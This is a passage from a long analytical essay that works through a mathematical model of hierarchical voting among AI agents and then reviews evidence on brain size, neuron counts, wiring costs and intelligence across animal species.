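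Hierarchy is useful only because attention is limited. Liu and colleagues prove that a single combiner with access to all the reports can do at least as well as any hierarchy. The argument is essentially the same one that showed a single system could imitate any team.

### Shared errors and the jury theorem

Reading more reports helps much less if they all contain the same mistakes. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is right on average but has an error variance (average squared error) of *v*, and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. We can then treat each error as the sum of a shared part, with variance ρ*v*, and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)*v*. Averaging the estimates leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the private part by *n*, so the average has error variance

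*v* × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If each estimate has variance *v*, the average of *k* independent estimates has variance *v*/*k*. Averaging *n* estimates with positive pairwise correlation ρ reduces variance as much as averaging *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.3, ten estimates are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, a hundred to 3.26, and a million to about 3.33. Amdahl's law has the same form, with the fraction of work that can't be divided in place of ρ.

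The best-known result about votes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. If their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three is right 64.8 percent of the time, among 11 about 75 percent, and among 101 about 98 percent. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and the majority in a large group is almost always wrong.

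The theorem requires votes to be independent given the correct answer. Once we know the correct answer, learning that one voter got it wrong must not change the probability that another did. Jurors who have heard the same misleading witness don't meet this condition. Copies of one language model probably don't either, since they have the same training and often the same prompt.

Liu and colleagues model shared errors by assuming that all voters cast the same vote with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently. If ρ is 0.3 and each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a huge electorate is right in nearly all of the 70 percent of cases where the votes are independent. In the other 30 percent, it is right only 60 percent of the time, like a single voter, which adds 18 percentage points. The majority is therefore right at most 88 percent of the time, however many voters there are.

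### When a voting tree beats one agent

Liu and colleagues then ask when a hierarchy of voting agents does better than a single agent with the same budget. At the bottom of the hierarchy, many agents answer the same yes-or-no question. Each combiner above them reads a few votes and passes the majority answer up, until one answer remains.

Giving a single agent more computing power also helps, with diminishing returns. Under the model's assumptions, an agent with compute *x* has a margin over chance of *kx*^β, at least while the margin is small. If β is 0.2, doubling the compute raises the margin by about 15 percent.

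Suppose each combiner reads three votes, the voters' errors are independent, and messages arrive without errors. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). A majority vote therefore changes the margin *u* = 2*p* − 1 to (3*u* − *u*³)/2. When *u* is small, *u*³ is negligible, so each layer multiplies the margin by about 1.5.

A tree with *L* layers has *N* = 3^*L* agents and multiplies their margin by 1.5^*L*. This is the same as *N*^*s*, where

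*s* = log 1.5 / log 3 ≈ 0.37.

Leaving aside the cost of messages, the comparison at a matched budget takes four steps:

1. One agent with the whole budget *B* has a margin of *kB*^β.
2. If *N* agents share the budget equally, each has a margin of *k*(*B*/*N*)^β, which is *kB*^β × *N*^(−β).
3. The tree multiplies this margin by *N*^*s*.
4. The final margin is *kB*^β × *N*^(*s* − β).

The tree therefore outperforms the single agent if *s* is greater than β and does worse if *s* is smaller. Adding agents widens the gap in either case.

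Imperfect messages lower *s*. Liu and colleagues define fidelity as one minus twice the share of votes that arrive reversed, so at 90 percent fidelity, 5 percent of votes are reversed. The gain per layer then falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and *s* falls to 0.27. At 60 percent fidelity, one vote in five is reversed, the gain is only 0.9, and the signal shrinks with each layer. Ten such layers would combine 59,049 agents into an answer with at most 35 percent of a single agent's margin. With majorities of three, the signal dies out unless fidelity exceeds two-thirds, which means fewer than one vote in six is reversed.

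Shared errors also reduce the gain. When the three voters cast a common vote, the majority just repeats it, which is a gain of 1 instead of 1.5. With fidelity γ, the gain per layer is then

γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × 1.5).

At ρ = 0.3 and perfect fidelity, this is 1.35, so a correlation of 0.3 does as much damage as reversing 5 percent of the votes. If both occur, *s* falls to about 0.18.

| Conditions in a tree of threes | Gain per layer | *s* | Margin with 27 agents, relative to one of them |
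|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect messages, independent errors | 1.5 | 0.37 | 3.4 |
| 90% fidelity, independent errors | 1.35 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| Perfect messages, correlation 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 90% fidelity, correlation 0.3 | 1.215 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 60% fidelity, independent errors | 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.7 |

A single agent with 27 times the compute would multiply its margin by 1.9 if β were 0.2, and by 2.7 if β were 0.3. At 90 percent fidelity with independent errors, the tree performs better than the single agent in the first case and worse in the second. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.3, the tree performs worse in both.

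Messages also use part of the budget. If they take *c* compute per agent, the best amount of compute for each agent's own work is *c*β/(*s* − β), so fewer, stronger agents are better when messages take a lot of compute or when *s* is only slightly above β. Suppose each message has 500 tokens, which one agent writes and another reads. In a tree of threes, this comes to about 1,500 tokens per agent. With β = 0.2, 90 percent fidelity and independent errors, each agent should get about 4,100 tokens for its own work. By Liu and colleagues' approximation, the tree then needs a total budget of at least about 13,000 tokens to beat the single agent.

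The condition also holds only while margins are small. At 90 percent fidelity, the tree's accuracy levels off at about 99 percent, which is hardly a restriction. At 70 percent fidelity, just above the dividing line, it levels off at 77 percent, so agents that are right 80 percent of the time on their own would do worse in the tree.

Larger groups raise *s* a little, to 0.42 for majorities of eleven with perfect messages, but Liu and colleagues prove that *s* can't exceed one half in any tree of this kind, so a voting tree has no advantage if β is one half or more. A combiner that could read 81 votes at once would multiply the margin by about 7.2, compared with 5.1 for four layers of three.

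That may be less unusual than it sounds, because an agent in the model can use its compute in any way, including answering the same question repeatedly and taking a majority vote. If its errors were independent across attempts, its β would be about one half, and it would not need to exchange any messages. So a tree of copies of the same agent can outperform the single agent only if the single agent gains less than this from extra compute, for instance because its attempts repeat the same mistakes, which the copies may well repeat too.

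### Simulations, and tasks that are not votes

Liu and colleagues tested their model only in simulations. They used majorities of five, a fidelity of 60 percent and agents that were right 52.5 percent of the time, and varied the correlation from 0 to 0.8. Estimates from 50,000 simulated cases closely matched the formula, which implies that the signal should die out in deep trees once the correlation passes about 0.24. But the simulated agents satisfied the model's assumptions, so the match is evidence that the mathematics is right, not that real agents behave this way. Liu and colleagues also point to similar patterns in Kim and colleagues' experiments with real agents, such as smaller gains when the single agent is already strong, but they did not use the model to predict the size of those gains.

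Researchers could test it more directly by measuring its main quantities. Running one agent with different amounts of compute would give β. They could measure fidelity by having one agent put a known answer into a message and another try to read it back, and the correlation by checking how often agents fail on the same questions.

I think the treatment of correlation is the weakest part of the model. It keeps ρ the same at every layer, as if each group's shared mistakes were unrelated to those of other groups. Higher layers can then correct the mistakes of lower ones, and with perfect messages the tree's accuracy approaches 100 percent for any ρ below 1. But if one blind spot affects all the agents, every group makes the same mistake and no later vote can correct it. The 88 percent limit in the earlier example would then also apply to the tree. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that correlation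 may vary with depth and leave this for later work.

The model also leaves out division of labour. Every agent in the tree answers the same question, whereas the four agents searching four archives each find something the others don't have. Liu and colleagues suggest treating a specialist's contribution as a signal about the final answer and using the correlation and the fidelity to account for differences between roles. That may be reasonable for some tasks, but those two numbers would then have to account for everything about how well the work divides. The model has a similar difficulty with tools, because an agent that runs a program to check an answer adds new evidence, not just another vote.

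Many tasks need only one agent to succeed, not a majority. If a hundred agents each have an independent 5 percent chance of finding a proof, and a program can check proofs reliably, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent, while a majority would almost never succeed. The model's budget is also a total amount of compute, so the comparison leaves out the time a tree saves when its 27 agents work in parallel, even if a single agent would take 27 times as long.

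## Brain size, neuron number and intelligence across species

Yudkowsky's comparison of researchers and the model of voting agents both depend on how quickly ability rises with size, and neither includes a measurement of that rate. Comparing animals might provide one, since their brains range from about a quarter of a milligram in a desert ant to as much as 9 kilograms in a sperm whale. But biologists disagree about which measure of brain size matters for intelligence, and species rank differently on each.

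### Brain mass and body mass

Elephants are the usual counterexample to the idea that intelligence depends on brain mass. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the brain of one adult male African elephant weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human's. Large animals generally have heavy brains. Among primates, body size alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size, according to *Whatever you want*.

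The encephalization quotient (EQ) tries to correct for this by dividing an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected of a mammal with its body weight. With both masses in grams, a common version is

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of 194 grams, so an actual brain of 1,500 grams gives an EQ of 7.7. A five-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of 3,500 grams and an EQ of 1.3. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that this puts elephants level with walruses, camels and squirrels, which doesn't fit what researchers have seen elephants do.

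EQ also misranks some primates. A typical capuchin monkey weighs 3 kilograms and has a 70-gram brain, which gives it an EQ of 2.8, while a typical gorilla weighs 120 kilograms and has a 500-gram brain, which gives it an EQ of only 1.7. Yet great apes behave more flexibly and do better on cognitive tests than capuchins.

One problem with EQ is that it can change when the brain doesn't. If the person in the example doubled in weight, their EQ would fall from 7.7 to 4.9. Something similar may happen in evolution. *Why big brains?* describes evidence that carnivores' brain size has lagged behind changes in their body size, so a low EQ could simply mean that a species has recently evolved a larger body.

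In *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, Willemet (2013) considers EQ unusable for two reasons. First, brain size rises with body size at different rates in different groups of mammals, so no single exponent fits them all. Fitting one line to insect-eating mammals and monkeys together makes the largest-brained monkeys look small-brained for their weight. Second, brains differ in their proportions, so two species with the same EQ can have quite different brains. Monkeys and apes, for example, have about twice as much neocortex (the layered outer part of a mammal's brain) as carnivores with a similar-sized medulla (the lowest part of the brainstem).

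### Counting neurons

Neurons do the processing, so their number may be a better measure than brain mass. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* that brain mass rises much faster than the number of neurons in rodents, while in primates the two rise at nearly the same rate. A primate therefore has many more neurons than a rodent with a brain of the same weight.

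The total number of neurons doesn't explain why humans are more intelligent than elephants, since an elephant has 257 billion and a human has 86 billion. But 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a part at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex is twice as heavy as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in a human's. Mammals usually have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while the elephant studied had almost 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk or very low-pitched calls.

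They conclude that humans outperform elephants because they have more neurons in the cortex. They also describe Herculano-Houzel's earlier proposal, that the best predictor was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that count, an elephant has about 256 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, which is evidence against the earlier proposal. The elephant supports the new proposal only weakly, because the same case was used to rule out the earlier one. The cerebellum may still matter. Magielse and colleagues review evidence that it contributes to working memory, decision-making and social understanding, and that the parts of it connected to the cortex's association areas expanded substantially in great apes and humans.

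Even within one order of mammals, the carnivores, brain size and neuron number can differ widely in how they rank species. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues counted neurons in eight carnivore species for *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017). Some of their results appear below, with the elephant and human figures for comparison.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
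|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 9.6 billion | 251 million |
| Lion | 199 g | 4.7 billion | 545 million |
| Dog | 86 g | 2.3 billion | 528 million |
| Cat | 35 g | 1.2 billion | 250 million |
| Raccoon | 34 g | 2.1 billion | 438 million |

A brown bear's brain is nine times as heavy as a cat's, but their cortices have the same number of neurons. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues think that large carnivores cannot get enough food to support both a huge body and a cortex with many neurons. The claim in their paper's title, that dogs have the most neurons, is less secure than it sounds. They examined two dogs and one lion. The dogs' average was slightly below the lion's count, and only the golden retriever exceeded it. With one or two animals per species, small differences between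 species mean little.

Birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's, but a region of their forebrain called the pallium has a similar role. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) studied 28 species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*. For brains of the same mass, birds such as parrots and songbirds had about twice as many neurons as monkeys and four times as many as rodents (Lewis, *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, 2016). A macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, although its brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’*, 2016). *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance* (Ströckens, 2022) suggests that crows and their relatives may be so capable because they have many neurons in the pallium.

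### How researchers compare intelligence

Relating neuron counts to intelligence also requires a measure of ability, and no single test suits an elephant, a crow and a lemur. One solution is to pool many tests. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* draws on two meta-analyses that combine test results from many primate species into scores for each genus. Deaner and colleagues used this approach and found that absolute brain size predicted the scores better than EQ did. Later primate studies have mostly found the same. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* describes absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain) as consistently better predictors than relative brain size.

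Another solution is to give many species the same task. *The comparative science of “self-control* describes how MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks:

- In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches someone move it. Searching in the old place counts as an error.
- In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, and the animal makes an error if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

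Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and social group size predicted it poorly. However, the link with brain volume may come mainly from monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* notes that, after allowing for shared ancestry, the correlation with brain size was significant in monkeys and apes (*p* < 0.01) but not in the other mammals (*p* = 0.71). Its reanalysis of the A-not-B task also found that only monkeys and apes scored above chance. That is weak evidence about birds and rodents, since the test included only three bird species and one rodent species.

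In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi and colleagues found that three members of the crow family did as well as great apes. Birds with larger brains did better than birds with smaller ones, but Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains* that the crows matched primates with much larger brains. Neuron counts could explain part of this, because birds' neurons are so densely packed. They explain less about parrots, which do poorly on the cylinder task despite having plenty of forebrain neurons and being good at waiting for a better reward. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* suggests that the task may be a poor way to measure their self-control. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports strong performance from a species with a very small brain.

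The cylinder task also tests only a small part of what people mean by intelligence. It requires an animal to hold back one unhelpful movement, which is less demanding than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. A species could do well on it and still be unable to plan or use tools.

Benson-Amram and colleagues set carnivores a more open-ended problem, in an experiment that *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites as evidence that relative brain size matters. They gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a steel mesh box with food inside, scaled to the animal's body, and 49 opened it. Species with larger brains for their body mass were more likely to succeed, though the estimate was imprecise (the fitted effect of brain volume was 8.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 16.3). Without body mass in the model, absolute brain volume had no clear effect (1.4, with an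 interval from −0.6 to 3.4). In primates, by contrast, absolute brain size is a better predictor than relative size.

The puzzle-box results also fit poorly with cortical neuron counts. Nine of 13 bears opened the box, but only 15 of 52 cats and 6 of 25 members of the dog family did. Yet a brown bear has about as many cortical neurons as a domestic cat and half as many as a dog. In the weasel family 8 of 17 succeeded, although the ferret, the only member of that family in Jardim-Messeder and colleagues' study, has only 39 million cortical neurons. The comparison is loose because, in some families, the counts come from one species and the tests from several. Strength and persistence may also matter. *In what sense are dogs special?* mentions that researchers who tested meerkats suspected that they solved problems through sheer persistence. It also reports that cats do no better than dogs on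 string-pulling puzzles but that raccoons seem to solve them easily, though dogs have the most cortical neurons of the three.

In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, both absolute and relative brain size predicted how well songbird species solved problems in captivity. Species that solved problems better also tended to have more reports of new foraging techniques in the wild, which suggests that the tests measured an ability relevant to wild behavior. Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, offer neuron numbers as an explanation for why both measures predict innovation. If birds with larger brains, whether in absolute terms or relative to body size, tend to have more neurons in the pallium, then either measure could predict innovation without causing it.

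### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Almost all of this evidence is correlational, but an experiment with guppies comes closer to changing brain size alone. Over five generations, researchers bred three lines of guppies for large brains relative to their bodies and three for small ones. Marhounová and colleagues then counted the neurons in 26 females from the large-brained lines and 27 from the small-brained lines. The large-brained fish had about 15.4 percent larger brains and 11.9 percent more neurons. Neuron density was similar in both groups, and earlier work had found no difference in the relative sizes of 11 brain regions, so the larger brains were roughly scaled-up versions of the smaller ones.

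In earlier experiments, the large-brained fish from these lines did better at learning numbers, finding their way through mazes, choosing mates, avoiding predators and unlearning a rule after the experimenter reversed it. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision probably doesn't explain the results. Marhounová and colleagues think the fish did better because they had more neurons.

This seems like the best evidence in the section that making one brain larger improves it, because the fish share a species, a body plan and a laboratory. But the extra neurons presumably came with extra connections, and selection may also have changed hormones, temperament or anything else that depends on the same genes. The fish also came from only six breeding lines, and chance differences between lines can look like effects of selection. Brain mass accounted for only 47 percent of the variation in neuron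 number among individual fish. Testing how well individual fish learn and then counting their neurons would show whether those with more neurons learned better than others with brains of equal mass.

### Is the number of neurons what matters?

Herculano-Houzel treats neurons as the brain's basic processing units and argues that an animal with more of them in the right place can process more information, largely regardless of its body size. Humans have about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate with a brain their size. On this view, humans are unusual because primates pack neurons densely and humans have the largest primate brain, so no special redesign of the brain is needed to explain them.

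The biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven have argued that larger brains often have more copies of circuits that smaller brains already have. A large animal could use a great many neurons for such copies, which can add precision without adding any new kind of thinking. When neurons measure the same thing with independent errors, halving the typical error of their average takes four times as many neurons. An eye that sees twice as finely both horizontally and vertically sends the brain four times as many points, and the brain may need four times as many copies of the same small circuit to process them.

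A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons but can learn to pick out a pattern that matches one it has just seen. If such abilities need only small circuits, how neurons connect must matter a great deal, and adding neurons won't produce an ability if the right circuit is missing.

This is a good reason to doubt that each extra neuron adds the same amount of ability, but repeated circuits can still be useful. Copies of a circuit that receive different inputs can learn different things, and an animal with more copies may remember more. The guppies with larger brains had more of roughly the same parts, yet they did better at learning, with no change in eyesight.

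A more recent dispute began in 2023, when Herculano-Houzel used the skull cavities of *Tyrannosaurus rex* and other large meat-eating dinosaurs to estimate how many neurons their forebrains had, and proposed that their cognition resembled that of monkeys and apes. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) defend their earlier criticism of this claim against a reply by Jensen and colleagues. Both groups agree that nobody can reliably estimate dinosaur neuron counts, but they disagree about how useful neuron counts are for predicting the behavior of living animals. Jensen and colleagues call the number of neurons in the telencephalon, which includes the cortex or pallium, the "best available brain-based proxy" for the cognitive performance of birds and mammals. Caspar and colleagues accept a link but think it is too noisy to predict how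 a species behaves.

Caspar and colleagues also think the direct evidence is thin. Jensen and colleagues cited 16 articles in support of the link, but Caspar and colleagues say none analysed neuron counts. Most used brain size, often relative to body size. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study, by Sol and colleagues, that used measured neuron counts and allowed for shared ancestry. It found a significant relationship, but only for new feeding behaviour in wild birds. Results within species are mixed, with support from guppies, none from laboratory mice, and moderate but complicated support from humans. Some small-brained fish also have abilities comparable to those of primates and other large-brained animals.

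Caspar and colleagues also object that neuron counts follow body mass. Body mass explains 78 to 82 percent of the variation in telencephalic neuron counts among mammals, about 90 percent among primates and 60 percent among birds. Even humans and ravens have about as many neurons as expected for their body mass and place in the evolutionary tree. They infer that some neurons probably serve the demands of a larger body, so a high count need not indicate unusual intelligence.

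This objection is weaker than the others. A species might evolve more neurons because its body is large and still think better as a result. The percentages are also calculated on logarithmic scales, which can make large differences look small. Suppose neuron counts among primates typically vary by a factor of four. If body mass explains 90 percent of that variation, the typical remaining spread is a factor of about 1.5, and one species could easily have twice as many neurons as another of equal weight.

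Caspar and colleagues had cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no sign of superior intelligence. They have withdrawn that argument because a new count from a minke whale suggests that the older figures were far too high. Whales were potentially the most damaging counterexample to Herculano-Houzel, and with the lower count, humans may well have more cortical neurons than any other animal. That would still be only one data point on whether neuron number explains intelligence, and people also learn from one another far more than other animals do.

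Jensen and colleagues may be right that neuron count is the best available proxy for intelligence, since the alternatives also do badly. But it may still be a poor guide to how intelligent a particular animal is.

### Brain volume and test scores in humans

Comparing people with one another avoids the large differences in brain organisation between species. By common estimates, brain volume measured from scans has a correlation of about 0.25 with intelligence test scores, so it statistically accounts for about 6 percent (0.25 squared) of the variation in scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, people whose brain volume is one standard deviation above the mean would score nearly 4 points above the mean on average. Many people with larger-than-average brains score below the mean.

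Estimates of the correlation have varied considerably between studies, and Magielse and colleagues cite work both for and against its existence. Small studies that find a strong relationship are probably easier to publish, which would inflate the average estimate.

The correlation also doesn't show how much the extra volume contributes to test scores. Good nutrition in childhood could increase both brain size and scores, as could a family's better health or greater wealth. Men have larger brains than women on average but no matching advantage in overall test scores, and Caspar and colleagues note that the relationship between scores and indirect measures of neuron number differs markedly between the sexes. Volume is also an uncertain guide to the number of neurons, since it includes other cells and wiring.

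A weak correlation is compatible with a real effect of size. Healthy adults' brains typically differ in volume by perhaps 10 percent, so even if size mattered a lot, other differences could easily obscure its effect. The human data are therefore little evidence of what would happen if a brain were four times as large.

### Separating size from organisation

Among species, the range of sizes is enormous, but organisation changes with it. Let *a* be the logarithm of an animal's ability, *n* the logarithm of its neuron count, and *o* the contribution of everything about its organisation that nobody has measured. If *a* = *qn* + *o*, then plotting ability against neuron count gives a line with slope

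*q* + cov(*n*, *o*) / var(*n*),

where cov(*n*, *o*) measures how strongly size and organisation vary together, and var(*n*) measures how much size varies. The slope equals *q*, the effect of size alone, only if better organisation is no more common in large brains than in small ones.

Suppose *q* is 0.3, so that doubling the number of neurons raises ability by 23 percent. If species with twice as many neurons also tend to have better organisation that adds 10 percent, their ability will be 35 percent higher, and *q* will appear to be 0.44. Adding elephants to the comparison could instead make *q* appear too low, because so many of their neurons are in the cerebellum. Comparing only close relatives reduces the problem but leaves less variation in size.

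A more basic difficulty with estimating *q* from animals is that the formula needs ability measured on a scale where "twice as much" means something, and test scores don't provide one. An ape that passes the cylinder task 90 percent of the time is not twice as intelligent as a monkey that passes 45 percent of the time. The comparisons can suggest that larger brains tend to do better, but not whether doubling the size of one brain achieves more than adding a second.

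The guppy experiment keeps organisation more constant, but it covers only a 12 percent increase in neurons. Quadrupling the count would take about twelve such increases in a row, and a brain that grew that much would probably have to change how its neurons connect.

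## The cost of connecting a larger brain

Neurons in a much larger brain would have to connect differently because each neuron has room for a limited number of synapses. Suppose every neuron has 10,000 synapses, each connecting it to a different neuron. In a brain of 70 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has, a neuron can then connect directly to at most one in 7,000 of the others. In a human brain of 86 billion neurons, it can connect directly to at most one in 8.6 million.

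*A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) uses round figures of 10 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, which gives any two neurons a one in a million chance of a direct link. The human average is probably nearer 2,000 synapses per neuron, since most of our neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each.

Each neuron in the mouse brain connects to one in 7,000 of the others. A human neuron would need about 12 million synapses to connect to the same fraction. If the fraction stays constant, the number of connections grows with the square of the number of neurons. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain, so it would need about 1.5 million times as many connections.

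In *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, Ringo (1991) used a model to argue that as brains grow, each neuron must connect to a smaller fraction of the others. If the fraction stayed the same, fibres would soon take up most of any increase in size, and they would push the neurons further apart, so signals would take longer to arrive. Because the fraction must fall, he concluded that larger brains may have more specialised parts.

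The sparsity of direct links matters less than these fractions suggest, because a signal can pass through intermediate neurons. If every neuron has 10,000 targets, a signal from one neuron could reach up to 100 million others in two steps and a trillion in three. At best, two steps would cover a mouse brain and three would cover a human one. Real brains need more steps because neighbouring neurons share many of their targets, but a few long-range connections can shorten the path considerably.

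### Why white matter grows faster than grey

Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons and their local connections. White matter consists mainly of axons, the long fibres that carry signals between distant regions. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, proposed an explanation for why white matter takes up a growing share of larger brains. If *G* is the volume of grey matter, *W* the volume of white matter and *T* the thickness of the cortex, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

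1. Each square centimetre of cortex sends out long fibres with about the same total cross-section, whatever the size of the brain.
2. The area of the cortex is *G*/*T*, so the total cross-section of the fibres is proportional to *G*/*T*.
3. If the fibres are arranged compactly, their typical length grows with the width of the brain, as *G*^(1/3).
4. Multiplying cross-section by length gives *W* ∝ *G*^(4/3) / *T*.

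If the cortex had constant thickness, the exponent would be 4/3, or about 1.33. But the cortex is slightly thicker in larger brains, and if *T* grows as *G*^0.1, the exponent falls to about 1.23. This matches the best fit that *paper a day* (2006), a blog summary of the work, reports for mammals from the pygmy shrew to the elephant.

Other measurements give similar but not identical exponents. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) covers 45 mammal species, and *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* covers 18 species of monkeys and apes, including humans.

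| Part of the brain and species | Exponent | White matter when grey matter grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex, shrew to elephant | 1.23 | 17 times |
| Neocortex, 45 mammals | 1.28 | 19 times |
| Cerebellum, 45 mammals | 1.13 | 13 times |
| Neocortex, 18 monkeys and apes | 1.18 | 15 times |

In Zhang and Sejnowski's explanation, the additional white matter covers the longer distances in a larger brain without giving each patch of cortex more connections. White matter can therefore take up more and more of the brain while the share of neurons that each neuron connects to keeps falling.

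The law may not be universal, though. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that white matter follows different curves in rodents and primates. The volume of the whole cortex, white matter included, grows with the number of its neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents but only 0.97 in primates. A cortex with ten times as many neurons would be about 45 times as large in a rodent and 9 times as large in a primate. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* also rejects a single law and attributes the ratio of white to gray matter to the way the cortex folds.

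If white matter scales with grey matter to the power of 1.23, a person with four times the normal amount of grey matter would have about 5.5 times the normal amount of white matter and a brain about 4.6 times the normal size. The extra wiring would be a burden but hardly a prohibitive one, at least if the person kept the same number of connections per patch of cortex. The estimate is rough, because a curve fitted across species may not apply within one species.

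### Delay between the hemispheres

Most fibres in the corpus callosum, which links the hemispheres, are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick and conduct slowly. Ringo and colleagues calculated in *Time is of the essence* (1994) that an average insulated fibre between the human temporal lobes takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. A neuron that fires a hundred times per second could fire two or three times in that period. A single crossing may be tolerable, but if a task required ten round trips between the two regions, the crossings alone would take more than half a second.

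They proposed that brains avoid this delay by keeping all the neurons for a demanding, time-critical task in one hemisphere. Tasks that use some of the same neurons would then end up on the same side, and the hemispheres would specialise. If so, elephants and whales should have highly specialised hemispheres too.

A brain could instead use thicker fibres, since signals travel along an insulated fibre at a speed proportional to its diameter. But if a brain doubles in width, its fibres must be twice as long, and they must also be twice as thick to keep the delay constant. Each fibre then has eight times the volume. If there are also eight times as many fibres, they need 64 times the space in a brain with only eight times the volume. *The brain timewise* describes such a design as catastrophic, partly because a baby with that brain could not be born.

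Larger brains thicken only a small fraction of their fibres. According to *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008), the fastest fibres cross the neocortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds in animals from shrews to whales. Most fibres stay thin, and *The brain timewise* puts the delays between human hemispheres at 3 to 300 milliseconds. A large brain can therefore send a small amount of urgent information across quickly, but most of its signals travel more slowly. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* suggests that the slow fibres may have their own uses, so some of the delay may not be a loss.

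Evidence on whether delay causes specialisation is mostly indirect. Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, describe a simulation by Ringo's group, which trained artificial networks with the callosal connections of a small or a large brain to distinguish patterns. When the researchers removed the links between the hemispheres, performance fell faster and further in the small-brain version, apparently because the large-brain version had learned to rely less on those links.

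Hänggi and colleagues then used brain scans to trace fibres in 138 people. The larger-brained half had brains 16 percent bigger on average than the other half, with 20 percent more traced fibres within the hemispheres but only 10 percent more between them. Their main statistical test compares raw counts, but there are about five times as many traced fibres within hemispheres as between them, so even a proportional increase would add more within. The ratio of between-hemisphere to within-hemisphere fibres is a better measure, and it fell as brain size rose across the whole sample. However, the fall was not significant among women or men alone, and the trend reversed in the 12 smallest and 18 largest brains.

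The prediction about other species is also hard to check. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* points out that no comprehensive study has compared the specialisation of the hemispheres even across primates.

If long distances between neurons are a disadvantage, packing neurons closely should help. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, combined 49 studies of how finely 672 animals from 33 species could tell larger quantities from smaller ones. The two strongest predictors were the density of cortical neurons and general cognitive ability. This fits the idea that short distances help, but the researchers had neuron densities for fewer species than they had neuron counts, and species with densely packed neurons may have other advantages.

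### What maps of brain connections show

A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. For large comparisons, researchers usually build one from scans that track how water diffuses along bundles of fibres. They can then count the steps between regions, though they can't see individual axons or synapses.

Assaf and colleagues compared the connectomes of 123 mammal species in 2020 and found that the average number of steps between regions hardly depended on brain size. Species with fewer connections between the hemispheres tended to have better-connected regions within each one. Brains may therefore compensate for weak long-range links with better connections within each hemisphere, which would explain how they can grow without losing much overall connectivity.

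The evidence from primates is less favourable to large brains. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares 14 primate species with cerebral volumes from 2.6 to 905 cubic centimetres. Larger brains had fewer long-range connections, longer paths between regions, and more local clusters. Their left and right hemispheres also differed more in their connections, as expected from Ringo's proposal. In a newer comparison, *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, larger brains had denser and more compact modules (groups of regions with more connections to each other than to the rest of the brain).

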